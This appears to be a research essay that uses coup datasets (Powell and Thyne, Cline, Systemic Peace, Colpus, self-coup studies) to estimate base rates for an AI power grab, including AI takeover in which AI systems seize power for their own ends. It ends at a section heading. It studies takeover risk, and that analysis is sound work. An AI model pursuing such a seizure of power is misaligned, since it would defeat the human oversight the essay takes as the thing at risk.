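# How often coups succeed and fail, and what the record says about an AI power grab

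## What is a coup attempt, and when does it count as a success?

A coup d'état is an attempt by soldiers or officials to remove their own country's leader illegally. Political scientists have listed such attempts worldwide from about 1950 onward, and roughly half of them failed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which 230 failed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a larger registry at the University of Illinois, lists 880 overt attempts, of which 408 failed.

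That frequency is a possible starting point for judging whether an AI power grab would probably fail too. The term covers an AI-enabled coup, in which people seize power by relying on advanced AI, and an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own ends. There is no historical record of either from which to calculate a frequency, so anyone who wants one has to use data on other events. Whether coups are a suitable substitute depends partly on what coup researchers counted.

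### Target, perpetrators and tactics

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" move by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. They first compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies, which largely agreed on whom a coup targets but disagreed considerably on who can carry one out.

A coup attempt must aim to remove the person at the top of the government. As an example of what this rule excludes, Powell and Thyne cite Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food. *News Update from Nepal* (2008), a bulletin from the German foundation FES, describes a revolt of this kind, in which more than 200 armed police in Banke district beat up their battalion chief in June 2008 and reached an agreement with the government the next day. That was a mutiny, since nobody tried to remove the prime minister. The rule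 can also exclude a military takeover of much of the government. In December 1964 South Vietnamese officers dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup because the officers left President Phan Khac Suu in office.

The perpetrators have to belong to the state, though not necessarily to the army. Half of the 14 earlier studies counted only coups by the armed or security forces. Powell and Thyne object that civilians in government often start a coup alone, and the army then decides whether it will work. In their example, Senegal's Prime Minister Mamadou Dia failed in 1962 because he could not win support across the military. A list of only military coups will tend to include the attempts that soldiers joined and leave out the ones they ignored, which raises the success rate.

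Ndiaye (2024) gives a more complicated account in *The political crisis of 1962 in Senegal and its portrayal*. Dia ran the government while Léopold Sédar Senghor was president. When deputies prepared a vote of no confidence, Dia had police clear the parliament building. The deputies met at the home of the assembly's president and passed the motion anyway, and soldiers arrested Dia the following day. Senghor accused Dia of a coup, but Dia's visible move was against parliament, and he was himself the head of the government. One could almost as easily classify the episode as a self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally takes extra power. The wording of Powell and Thyne's rule also matters, because the codebook to their dataset refers to the "head of state", which can only mean Senghor, while their article refers to the chief executive, which could mean either man in a system with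 both a president and a head of government. The case is good evidence that civilians start coups, but a shaky example of an attempt on a chief executive.

An overthrow can still count as a coup if foreign powers helped, but not if they did the main work. Powell and Thyne include the overthrow of Mohammad Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 because Iranians carried it out, though it probably would not have happened without the CIA. They exclude the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 because the Tanzanian army drove him out. The removal of Jean-Bédel Bokassa from the Central African Republic, also in 1979, falls between these two cases. Powell and Thyne list it as a coup. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), which rechecks their list for autocracies in an appendix, calls it an invasion led by French paratroopers and removes it because the man who replaced Bokassa had already broken with the regime.

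Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if the tactics are illegal and visible. They leave out the 2008 episode in which Thailand's army chief "bluntly" advised the prime minister to step down, because he broke no law. They also leave out plots that were never acted on. They do not require violence, because most coup attempts are bloodless, and a minimum death toll would exclude those while keeping events that are closer to civil war.

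### What a coup is not

These rules separate coups from four other ways rulers fall. In a revolution, large numbers of ordinary people force the change. In an insurgency, armed outsiders fight the state. An assassin may kill a leader without planning to take over the government, and an invading army comes from abroad. Older datasets often mixed these up with coups. When Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 doubtful entries from earlier lists, they reclassified 153 as rebel fighting, 43 as popular protest, 25 as assassination attempts and 18 as the work of foreign governments or mercenaries.

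Some events are easy to rule out as coups. The student protests that led to the resignation of South Korea's president in 1960 involved no move from within the government. When rebels in El Salvador launched their first big offensive in 1981, they called on soldiers to defect, but no part of the state helped them. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) draws much the same lines for a separate dataset. It also classes Uganda in 1979 as an invasion and the Sandinista victory in Nicaragua that year as a rebel takeover.

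Assassinations are harder to classify because a killing can be the first step of a coup, and researchers can disagree about whether a coup took place. Powell and Thyne count the 1958 killing of King Faisal II of Iraq, which came out of a conspiracy within the state. They exclude the 1994 killing of President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda as the work of outsiders, but *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists Rwanda in its table of successful coups, with Habyarimana as the ousted leader and a date of 7 April 1994.

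Insiders made the attempts that remain after this sorting. Coup plotters typically start with rank, weapons, access to the leader or some mixture of these. The success rate applies to people in that position and does not directly measure how often guerrillas or crowds win.

### The seven-day rule

Some coup attempts collapse within hours and are easy to classify, but others partly succeed. The Soviet plotters of 1991 sidelined Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, which hardly anyone would call a success. Powell and Thyne therefore count a coup as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They add "(or their agents)" on their current data page, so a coup in which officers put someone else in power can also qualify. Because of the seven-day rule, coders may have to wait before recording an outcome. After a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they entered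 the event provisionally and said that the outcome would follow within a week.

Powell and Thyne took the seven-day threshold from earlier scholars and admit that it is "somewhat arbitrary". The seventh day has no special political significance. They also concede that a test from Rosemary O'Kane's 1987 book on the likelihood of coups is stronger in theory. O'Kane counted a coup as successful if it installed a government of the conspirators' choosing. This is closer to what most people mean by success, because it depends on whether the plotters got what they wanted.

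O'Kane's test is hard to apply because it depends on what the conspirators wanted. In August 2005 officers in Mauritania overthrew President Maaouya Ould Taya, then organized elections and barred members of the military from running. The coup succeeded completely if the officers wanted to be rid of Taya and his system, but fell short if they wanted to rule. Powell and Thyne point out that coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy and freedom, so their statements don't establish their aims. The officers' council also governed Mauritania until April 2007, so for at least twenty months the country seems to have had a government of the conspirators' choosing. Two coders could apply O'Kane's test in good faith and get opposite answers, but they would agree if the test were whether the conspirators held power for a set length of time.

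Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least a month, so a junta that falls in its third week counts as a success in Powell and Thyne's data but a failure in theirs. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* has no waiting period and counts a coup as a success if the leader loses power during the event, regardless of what happens to the plotters. If officers depose a president and a rival faction pushes them aside two days later, the coup succeeded by that standard but failed by Powell and Thyne's, because the officers did not last a week. The 2005 coup in Mauritania, though a hard case for O'Kane's test, counts as a success by all three of these standards.

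A coup can succeed by any of the three standards without changing the system of rule. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* counts 78 successful coups against autocrats between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 replaced the leader within the same regime and 38 brought the regime down.

### What "about half" measures

A base rate is how often something happened in a class of past cases, used as a first estimate for a new one. Someone who heard on 29 August 2026 that a coup was under way in Niger, and knew nothing else, could have started with about a one-half chance of success, then adjusted it as news came in about which units had moved and where the president was. The estimate depends on the class. Powell and Thyne found that a third of the attempts in Europe succeeded, compared with more than half of those in Africa, and it isn't always obvious which class a new case belongs to.

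The one-half figure is also a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one thing *given* that another has already happened. Here it is the chance that a coup succeeds given that someone has launched it. The chance that anyone launches a coup in a particular country in a particular year is a separate quantity, and a much smaller one. The Powell and Thyne dataset, extended to 2023, holds 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. Over the same period the world went through more than 12,000 country-years, a country-year being one country observed for one year. Dividing the first number by the last gives about 4 attempts per 100 country-years. To get the rate of successful coups, multiply the two probabilities:

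successes per country-year = attempts per country-year × chance of success given an attempt ≈ 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02

So there were about 2 successful coups for every 100 country-years. The share of country-years with any attempt is somewhat below 4 percent, because some countries had several attempts in one year (the codebook has room for four). Coups are rare, but the ones people launch often succeed, as one would expect if most people who might stage a coup consider their chances and decide against it.

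The 4 percent figure is an average across very different countries. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, or about two every three years, while South Africa has had none since 1950. The risk was well below average for most countries in most years, and far above it for a few.

Confusing the chance that a coup is attempted with the chance that an attempt succeeds leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who hears that half of coups succeed may conclude that governments are fragile, when nearly all of them get through nearly every year without an attempt. Hearing that coups are rare may lead someone to conclude that one already in progress will probably fail. Likewise, the claim that an AI power grab would probably fail is about what happens once somebody tries, not how likely anybody is to try.

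Last, the figure has a margin of error, a range that allows for luck. If you toss a fair coin 491 times, the share of heads will fall within 4.4 percentage points of half about 95 times in 100. The usual formula for this margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of cases. Applied to the coup record, it gives a range of roughly 45 to 54 percent, which is fairly narrow because n is large. Europe had only 12 attempts up to 2010, four of them successful, so the formula gives 33 percent plus or minus 27 points, a range too wide to tell us much.

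The formula wrongly assumes that coups are independent and have the same chance of success. Powell and Thyne list two coups in Congo-Brazzaville in August 1968; *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* treats them as stages of a single struggle that ended in early September. When one attempt leads to the next, the cases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, so the true margin of error is wider. The formula also doesn't account for disputes over coding. If researchers moved 22 of the 491 cases from success to failure, the success rate would drop by about 4.5 percentage points, as much as the formula's entire margin of error.

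## How many coup attempts since 1950 have failed?

Between 46 and 59 percent of coup attempts since 1950 have failed, depending on the list. Four research teams have tried to record every coup attempt in the world since about the end of the Second World War. They disagree about what a coup is and how much evidence is needed to count one, and both choices affect the failure rate.

### From 2,141 candidates to 457 attempts

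Powell and Thyne began by pooling 14 earlier lists, which gave them 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. Many entries lacked a month or a day. The two researchers could match 882 of them to entries with fuller dates, which left 1,259 alleged coups to check. For 377 of these, at least two lists agreed on the exact date and the outcome, so confirming them was easy. Powell and Thyne searched news archives for the rest and could confirm only 73. Finally, they combed major news media from 1950 to 2010 for anything the earlier lists had missed, and added seven cases:

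377 + 73 + 7 = 457 attempts

They count seven new cases but name ten. Seven of the ten date from 2008 to 2010, after the pooled lists end. The other three took place in the Seychelles in 1977, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Fiji in 2000. So the search found very few cases that earlier scholars had missed in the years they covered, although one of the three was the well-known attempt against Gorbachev.

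Of the 457 attempts, 227 succeeded and 230 failed. They took place in 94 countries.

Powell and Thyne were much stricter than most of the people whose lists they used. They rejected 16 percent of the entries they checked from one source and 49 percent from another, mostly because there was too little evidence, no open move or no insider involved. Their codebook also shows that three of the 14 lists contain only successful coups. Failures could therefore come from at most 11 lists, which may have tilted the pool slightly toward successes.

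The dataset has grown slowly since. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, which documents a copy of the data that runs to 2015, gives 474 attempts. The update to 2023 has 491, of which 245 succeeded and 246 failed. Over 13 years, the dataset had a net gain of 34 attempts and 18 successes, and the success rate rose from 49.7 to 49.9 percent.

Powell and Thyne may make bigger changes to their totals. In August 2026 they announced on their data page that updates "in the coming weeks" would bring "substantial revisions". In mid-November the page still had that notice and no revised totals.

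The coders will have to decide how to classify at least four events since 2023. An attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 failed, according to *Niger's Failed Coup Reveals Junta Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, describes three more from late 2025. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October and in Guinea-Bissau in November, and an army faction in Benin tried and failed in December. Counting these as two successes and two failures would leave the rate at 49.9 percent.

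Madagascar is harder to classify because Powell and Thyne count only illegal moves, and the new authorities say everything that happened was legal. An army unit sided with youth protesters, the president left the country, parliament began to impeach him, and the constitutional court declared a power vacuum. The unit announced that it was taking over only after the court's declaration. The African Union judged this an unconstitutional change of government and suspended the country.

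### Three other lists

The Cline Center's registry is more than twice as long. The version of February 2026 contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which are plots that never reached an open move. The success rate depends heavily on whether one includes the plots:

without plots: 472 / (472 + 408) = 53.6 percent

with plots: 472 / (472 + 408 + 281) = 40.7 percent

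The 53.6 percent figure is the one comparable to Powell and Thyne's, because both exclude plots. The 40.7 percent figure is a rough estimate of how often known conspiracies end with the conspirators in power. It isn't a reliable estimate for all conspiracies, because nobody knows how many plots stayed secret.

The success rate of overt attempts is easy to confuse with the lower rate that also counts plots as failures. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses Cline data for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 and reports 376 country-years with a successful coup and 463 with a failed one, a success rate of 44.8 percent. Counting by country-year can only reduce the number of failures, because two failures in the same country and year become one. But the Cline Center's registry lists only 352 failed attempts through 2023, so the 463 must include plots. The 44.8 percent is therefore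 about ten points below the success rate of overt attempts in Cline's own figures.

The Cline registry is so long partly because its compilers define a coup more broadly. They include events that rebels started and also self-coups, 52 of which Powell and Thyne excluded. The Cline Center classes the events at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup". A leader who attempts a self-coup already controls the government, so including self-coups may raise the success rate. The compilers do require at least two sources for each event, and in an earlier revision they removed events with fewer.

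The Center for Systemic Peace, which collects data on political violence, publishes a third list. Marshall and Marshall (2016) say in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* that they started with Keesing's Record of World Events, a digest of world news, and checked the result against several other datasets. They leave out countries whose population never reached 500,000. They are confident that they found every successful coup, describe their coverage of failed attempts as good, and are less confident in their lists of plots.

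Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide* (2017) counts 225 successful coups and 328 failed attempts in this list up to November 2017, a success rate of 40.7 percent. This happens to match the Cline rate with plots included, although these totals exclude plots. The successes include the takeover in Zimbabwe, which was then only days old. Princeton University's *Coups d'Etat 1946-2021* catalogs a later edition that extends the list by four years.

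Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) built Colpus, the newest of the four datasets, to record who the plotters were and what they wanted. Their paper, *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, separates coups that significantly change the ruling coalition ("regime change coups") from coups that keep the coalition and replace the leader ("leader reshuffling coups"). Earlier researchers had linked poverty to coups in general, but it predicts only regime change coups.

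*The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, reports from Colpus data that about half of all coup attempts since 1946 failed, and that nearly three-quarters took place in dictatorships. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023) uses an updated version of the same data and counts 222 attempts in Africa up to 2022, in 45 of the continent's 54 countries.

A success rate for each type of coup is harder to produce than the split itself, because a researcher can classify a successful coup by who governed afterward but has to judge what the plotters of a failed one would have done. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which sorts Powell and Thyne's events in autocracies the same way, includes a failed coup of each type from Haiti. In April 1970 a coast guard commander, Octave Cayard, took three ships and shelled the presidential palace, then sailed to the American base at Guantanamo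 when no wider revolt followed. The paper classifies this as a failed regime change coup, on the assumption that Cayard would have shut the ruling Duvalier family out of power. In April 1989 four officers kidnapped the military ruler Prosper Avril and drove him to the airport, where his guards rescued him. The paper classifies this as a failed reshuffling.

Both judgments seem reasonable, but the coders admit that some of their decisions are subjective. The nearly even split among successful coups doesn't show which type succeeds more often, because that also depends on how one sorts the failures.

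### The totals side by side

The table gives totals for overt attempts, excluding plots unless a row includes them. The regional rows come from Powell and Thyne's original data.

| List | Period | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original | 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | 49.7% |
| – Africa | 1950–2010 | 87 | 82 | 51.5% |
| – Americas | 1950–2010 | 70 | 75 | 48.3% |
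| – Middle East | 1950–2010 | 33 | 39 | 45.8% |
| – Asia | 1950–2010 | 33 | 26 | 55.9% |
| – Europe | 1950–2010 | 4 | 8 | 33.3% |
| Same dataset, updated | 1950–2023 | 245 | 246 | 49.9% |
| Cline Center, version 2.1.3 | 1945–2023 | 443 | 352 | 55.7% |
| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 53.6% |
| Version 2.2.2 with plots as failures | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 689 | 40.7% |
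| Systemic Peace, via Pew Research Center | 1946–Nov. 2017 | 225 | 328 | 40.7% |
| Colpus, via Timoneda and colleagues | since 1946 | – | – | about half |

Systemic Peace is the outlier. Its one-month rule for success explains some of the gap, but probably not much. For its 40.7 percent success rate to match Powell and Thyne's, about 50 of its failures would have to be juntas that lasted more than a week but less than a month. That seems far too many, since it equals a fifth of all the successes in Powell and Thyne's updated list.

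The number of failures better explains the difference. Systemic Peace and Powell and Thyne's update list similar numbers of successes (225 and 245), but Systemic Peace lists 328 failures and the update only 246, even though the update runs six years longer. Powell and Thyne used the 2007 edition of the Systemic Peace list as one of their 14 sources, and they rejected 124 of the 434 entries they checked from it. Most of the 80 or so extra failures are quite possibly events they rejected. If so, the success rate is near 50 percent by their standard of evidence and near 40 percent by Marshall and Marshall's.

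Adding more obscure events to the Cline registry lowered its overall coup success rate by two percentage points. Between version 2.1.3, published in February 2024, and version 2.2.2, two years later, the compilers added 161 events, of which 29 were realized coups, 56 were failed attempts and 76 were plots. About a third of the added overt attempts succeeded, well below the rate in the older data.

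### How independent are the lists?

Four lists put the success rate between 41 and 54 percent, but the teams did not work separately, so the lists are weaker evidence than four independent counts would be. Powell and Thyne built their dataset from other people's, including Marshall and Marshall's. In mid-2011, Marshall and Marshall compared their list with Powell and Thyne's and added some cases from it.

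The Cline registry depends even more on the others. According to the Cline Center's version history, the first release in 2013 combined five sources. Three of them were also among the 14 that Powell and Thyne used: the 2007 Systemic Peace list, the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators* and Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*. The compilers later added events from Powell and Thyne's final dataset. In 2025 they reviewed the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them, and in 2026 they added 47 from Colpus.

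The teams also drew on similar news coverage. The *New York Times* accounts for 77 percent of the sources that Powell and Thyne cite, partly because they preferred it when several sources were available. They also used Keesing's, which Marshall and Marshall used as their starting point. An attempt that neither publication reported could easily be missing from both lists.

The teams judged separately whether each event was a coup and whether it had succeeded, so their decisions are some check on one another. For example, *African coups in the COVID-19 era* counts 11 attempts between August 2020 and November 2022, seven of them successful. One of the seven is Chad in April 2021, when rebels killed President Idriss Déby in battle and the generals installed his son in place of the constitutional successor. This does not seem to fit Powell and Thyne's definition, because there was no sitting executive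 left to unseat. Without Chad, the count is six successes in ten attempts.

So agreement between the lists is decent evidence that careful people classify known events similarly, but much weaker evidence that no others occurred.

### Regions and countries

Success rates in Powell and Thyne's five regions range from 33 percent in Europe to 56 percent in Asia, but the differences may be due to chance. Asia's rate is only 10 points above the Middle East's, and the margins of error are about 13 points for Asia, which had 59 attempts, and 12 for the Middle East, which had 72. Europe's 12 attempts are too few to support any conclusion. A regional average is therefore little better than the world average for estimating the odds that a new coup will succeed.

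The differences between countries are larger. In the 2023 update, these eleven countries had at least ten attempts each:

- Haiti: 9 of 13 succeeded (69 percent)
- Syria and Thailand: 8 of 12 each (67 percent)
- Guatemala: 5 of 10 (50 percent)
- Bolivia: 11 of 23 (48 percent)
- Ecuador and Burundi: 5 of 11 each (45 percent)
- Sudan: 6 of 17 (35 percent)
- Argentina: 7 of 20 (35 percent)
- Iraq: 4 of 12 (33 percent)
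- Venezuela: 0 of 13

Together they account for 154 of the 491 attempts, or nearly a third. Without Venezuela's 13 failures, the global success rate would be 51.3 percent instead of 49.9.

### How wide is the margin of error?

For Powell and Thyne's original 457 attempts, the usual formula gives:

p = 227 / 457 = 0.497

p(1 − p) / n = 0.250 / 457 = 0.000547

1.96 × √0.000547 = 0.046

The failure rate for coup attempts since 1950 is 50.3 percent, plus or minus 4.6 percentage points. The success rate has the same margin and lies between about 45 and 54 percent.

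This range is too narrow if some countries have persistently higher success rates than others, because a tenth attempt in the same country is then weaker evidence about coups in general than a first attempt somewhere new. Venezuela seems to have a persistently low rate. All 13 of its attempts failed. If each had had an even chance of success, the probability of that would have been 1 in 8,192. The probability of such a run in at least one of the eleven countries would still have been only about 3 in 1,000.

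A chi-square test compares the variation among the eleven countries with what luck alone would produce if they all had the same underlying success rate of 44 percent, their combined record (68 of 154). For each country, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected number of successes, then divides by n × p × (1 − p), the variance due to luck, where n is the number of attempts and p is the 44 percent success rate. If only luck were at work, the eleven results should add up to about 10. They add up to 20.6, so the countries vary about twice as much as luck alone would explain.

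Venezuela contributes half of that total. Repeating the test without it gives the other ten countries a combined rate of 48 percent and a total of 9.3, compared with about 9 expected from chance alone. Chance could easily have produced the gap between Haiti's 69 percent and Argentina's 35 percent, because each country had so few attempts. The test can't prove that the ten countries had the same underlying rate, since it would miss small differences with so little data.

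Multiplying the margin by the square root of 20.6/10, or about 1.44, allows for the extra variation. This widens the margin from 4.6 to 6.6 points and gives a range of 43 to 56 percent. The correction is crude because it comes from countries with unusually many attempts. Most others had only a few, so repeated attempts in one place matter less there.

Successive attempts can also be linked, as the two in Congo-Brazzaville in 1968 were. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* counts two successes in Mali within nine months. In August 2020, officers including Colonel Assimi Goïta overthrew President Ibrahim Keïta. They set up a transitional government with Goïta as vice president, and he used the position to handpick members of the interim legislature and put officers in 13 of the country's 20 governorships. In May 2021 he overthrew the transitional president. Goïta had far more control over the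 state the second time, largely because the first coup had succeeded.

The 40.7 percent from Systemic Peace falls below even the wider range of 43 to 56 percent. The choice of list therefore affects a starting estimate more than luck in the outcomes does.

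## What do the counts leave out?

Every list of coups omits some attempts to take power, and the omissions affect the success rate. In a typical coup, somebody who wants to remove the leader finds allies, makes a plan, sends troops to the palace or the television station, and then either holds on to power or loses it. Outsiders see little of this before the troops move.

Every list leaves out coups that people considered but never plotted, because nobody can count them. The Cline Center includes plots, and counts 281 conspiracies. Marshall and Marshall also include plots, and separate those that officials reported thwarting from "alleged" plots, for which there was usually less of a formal legal process. Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, as does Colpus, which requires a concrete, observable and illegal action. A few of the older lists contain only successful coups.

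The later in a coup's development a list starts counting, the higher its success rate. The rate is 100 percent for a list of successful coups, about half for overt attempts, and about 41 percent for the Cline data when plots are included. A complete list of intended coups, if one could exist, would surely give a far lower rate.

### Plots, rumors and invented coups

Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumors partly because large news organizations often ignore them as too minor to report, so any list would be incomplete. Governments also have an incentive to invent or exaggerate plots. Powell and Thyne quote Harvey Kebschull's 1994 article on failed coups, *Operation 'Just-Missed'*, which warned that a reported plot could be "deliberately contrived nonsense" that helps a regime impose emergency rule or suppress a particular group. For the same reason, they reject cases that rest only on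 allegations at a later trial.

One excluded case is from Haiti, where the government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged coup plot. Even if the allegation was true, nobody can tell whether the officers would have gone through with the coup.

*When Are Coups Fake News?*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes how, in September 1972, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines fabricated a Communist attempt to assassinate his defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and used it as a pretext for martial law. Timoneda and colleagues find that dictators often concentrate power after a failed coup, so rulers have good reason to fake one.

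Some incumbents have staged coup attempts, according to Political Violence at a Glance. A staged attempt with real soldiers in the street could be counted even when a dataset requires an overt move. It would always be recorded as a failure, because the incumbent behind it is already in power. Any staged coups in the data therefore make the success rate of real ones look too low, though nobody seems to know how many there are.

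### The 809 rejected events

Powell and Thyne rejected 809 of the 1,259 doubtful entries they checked, for these reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the event happened | 171 | 21.1% |
| No overt attempt to seize power | 167 | 20.6% |
| Rebel or insurgent fighting | 153 | 18.9% |
| Date too vague to match to an event | 89 | 11.0% |
| Self-coup | 52 | 6.4% |
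| Chief executive not the target | 46 | 5.7% |
| Legal attempt to remove the executive | 45 | 5.6% |
| Popular protest | 43 | 5.3% |
| Assassination attempt | 25 | 3.1% |
| Foreign governments or mercenaries | 18 | 2.2% |

(Their article prints 139 for the vague dates, but its percentages and its total only work with 89.)

Many of these rejections have little to do with how often coups succeed, because a student protest is not a coup and many of the entries with vague dates are probably duplicates. For example, one earlier list gives no month or day for a successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961, while other lists have coups on three different dates that year. Powell and Thyne could not tell which of these the entry referred to.

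The 171 events without evidence are a bigger problem. Powell and Thyne think a handful were data-entry mistakes, such as the wrong country or year. They suspect others were real events that earlier scholars knew about from foreign-language sources or personal expertise. Edward Luttwak, who had long experience in foreign policy, may have had such knowledge, and about a quarter of his rejected entries are in this group.

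If some of the 171 were real coup attempts, most of them probably failed. A successful coup is hard to miss because the country has a new ruler. In the most extreme case, all 171 were real and all failed:

227 / (457 + 171) = 36.1 percent

The true figure is probably well above that, since some of the events never happened, but it is most likely below 49.7 percent. The Cline registry also suggests a lower figure, since only about a third of the overt attempts its compilers added in the past two years had succeeded.

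### Did the press miss some places and periods?

Powell and Thyne relied heavily on Western news media, which might have missed coups in countries with few foreign correspondents. To test for this, they looked at the reported places and dates of the events they couldn't verify. If they had missed real coups because coverage was thin, a larger share of the alleged events should be unverifiable in poorly covered regions and in earlier years.

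The share of unverifiable events was somewhat higher in the regions that Western media cover least, but the differences were small enough to be chance. A chi-square test gave 4.27 (p = 0.37), so differences at least this large would turn up 37 percent of the time if the regions were alike. Later years tended to have fewer unverifiable events, but the correlation was weak (−0.15, p = 0.25). The 2000s had the fewest, as one would expect, but the 1950s had the next fewest, even though one would expect many that early.

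Powell and Thyne take these results as a sign that there is little bias by region or period, but the tests could have missed such bias. Judging by its p-value, the correlation is based on about 60 yearly figures, too few for a correlation below roughly 0.25 to be statistically significant. The tests also use only events that an earlier scholar had listed, so an attempt that no scholar had heard of can't show up as unverifiable. The low figure for the 1950s might mean only that the earlier lists contained few obscure events from that decade.

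A more serious limit for the success rate is that the tests show only whether Powell and Thyne missed more coups in some places than in others. If the press missed a fifth of failed attempts everywhere, in every decade, both tests would show no difference, but the success rate would still be too high.

### Errors in opposite directions

The one-half figure overstates how often conspirators succeed, because it leaves out plots that were foiled or abandoned and attempts that collapsed too quietly for anyone to report. Counting invented plots makes the rate too low, because it adds failures that never happened.

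The 167 events with no overt move, which were mostly plots and rumors, give some idea of the size of these errors. The success rate in Powell and Thyne's original data depends on how many of the 167 one believes in and adds to the failures:

all 167 genuine: 227 / (457 + 167) = 36.4 percent

half genuine: 227 / (457 + 84) = 42.0 percent

none genuine: 227 / 457 = 49.7 percent

Nobody knows the right proportion. Even the lowest of these figures may be too high for conspirators in general, because it includes only plots that somebody discovered or alleged. If three officers meet twice, lose their nerve and never mention it again, no newspaper will report it. A successful coup has to become public, so nearly all the plots missing from the record are ones that were abandoned or failed.

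Once tanks have surrounded the presidential palace, a reasonable starting estimate of the coup's chance of success is one half, or perhaps a little less to allow for unreported failures. An officer deciding whether to join a conspiracy should start from a lower estimate, because many conspiracies never lead to an attempt.

### Self-coups

Powell and Thyne's data also omit another large group of insiders, the leaders who illegally extend their own power through self-coups. Unlike the missing plotters, most of them succeed. The 52 self-coups among the rejected events are a poor guide to how many there were, because most of the earlier lists were not designed to include them. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, used eight datasets and original research to identify 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet the criteria. The 147 alone equal 30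 percent of the 491 ordinary coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's update.

The count depends heavily on the definition. Goldsmith includes only rapid moves. Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* (2023) also includes gradual ones, such as Viktor Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary. It finds 495 takeovers by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019.

One of the two main sources for success rates is a December 2024 Asia Times article by John Chin and Joe Wright, who work on the Colpus dataset. They recorded 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four out of five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups. Over half of the 46 were moves against the courts or the legislature, and around 40 percent were attempts to undermine elections or keep the winners out of office. Chin and Wright count only illegal acts, so they leave out Evo Morales of Bolivia,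 who got around his term limit in 2017 with the courts' approval.

Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts 83 "autocoups" between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77.1 percent) succeeded. An earlier draft by Zhu counted 110 attempts up to 2024, of which 87 (79.1 percent) succeeded, so dropping a quarter of the cases hardly changed the success rate.

Zhu's definition of an autocoup is quite different from Chin and Wright's. It covers extensions of a leader's time in office beyond the original limit, including those made by formally legal means. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, made the term "self-coup" famous in 1992 by dissolving Congress and ruling by decree, but Zhu dates his autocoup to the 1993 constitutional change that let him run again. Zhu also discusses Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who obtained the right to a second term, served it and left office, which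 few people would put in the same category as a military coup.

Including such mild cases does not appear to explain the high success rate. Changing the rules to allow re-election was the most common method in Zhu's data and worked in 26 of 37 cases (70 percent), while the other methods combined worked in 38 of 46 (83 percent). All ten leaders who abolished term limits succeeded, as did all eight who delayed or canceled elections. The clearest exception was refusing to accept an election defeat, as Donald Trump did after the 2020 election. This method failed in all three cases in Zhu's table.

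Some of the coding looks unreliable. According to the text of the thesis, refusing defeat succeeded once in four attempts, and Indonesia's President Sukarno failed in his 1963 attempt to become president for life. But the table shows that last method succeeding in all seven attempts. Mistakes of this size would not close the gap with ordinary coups. With 83 cases, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which puts the success rate between 68 and 86 percent.

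A bigger concern is that the two rates may not measure the same thing. Coup plotters have to take power and hold it for a week, while a president who wants a third term only has to keep power. Quiet failures may also be missing here, as they are for ordinary coups. A president who sounds out party leaders about another term and then drops the idea leaves little trace. But Zhu's dataset would need 45 more failures, in addition to the 19 it has, to bring the success rate down to one half. It's hard to believe that so many open attempts by heads of government went unnoticed.

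Adding self-coups to the ordinary coups would raise the overall success rate by a few points. With Zhu's cases it becomes:

(245 + 64) / (491 + 83) = 53.8 percent

With Goldsmith's 147 cases included, and assuming four-fifths of them succeeded, the combined success rate would be about 57 percent. That figure isn't very useful because it averages two groups with very different odds. An estimate of a new power grab's chances should start with whether the person behind it already runs the government.

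### Why leaders in office do better

Zhu suggests several reasons for the gap. Leaders in office can use the state's money and institutions, and they tend to have influence over judges, legislators and the security services. They can move gradually, which gives them time to win over other elites. They often work through constitutional amendments or court rulings, and it is harder to organize resistance to a court ruling than to tanks.

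These suggestions are plausible, but Zhu does not test them separately, and the data fit some better than others. Canceling elections is among the most blatant violations, yet it worked every time. It should have failed more often if a legal appearance were very important. Zhu concludes that success depends on the leader's control over the army, the courts and the legislature, and that leaders who have this control can break the rules openly. On that view, canceling an election is mostly a sign that the leader was already strong, and a weak president who copied the method would probably fare worse.

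A president attempting a self-coup probably also benefits from military obedience. The organizers of an ordinary coup have to persuade soldiers to break the chain of command, and every officer they approach might report them. A president can send orders down that chain, so soldiers help the self-coup by doing as they are told.

### South Korea, December 2024

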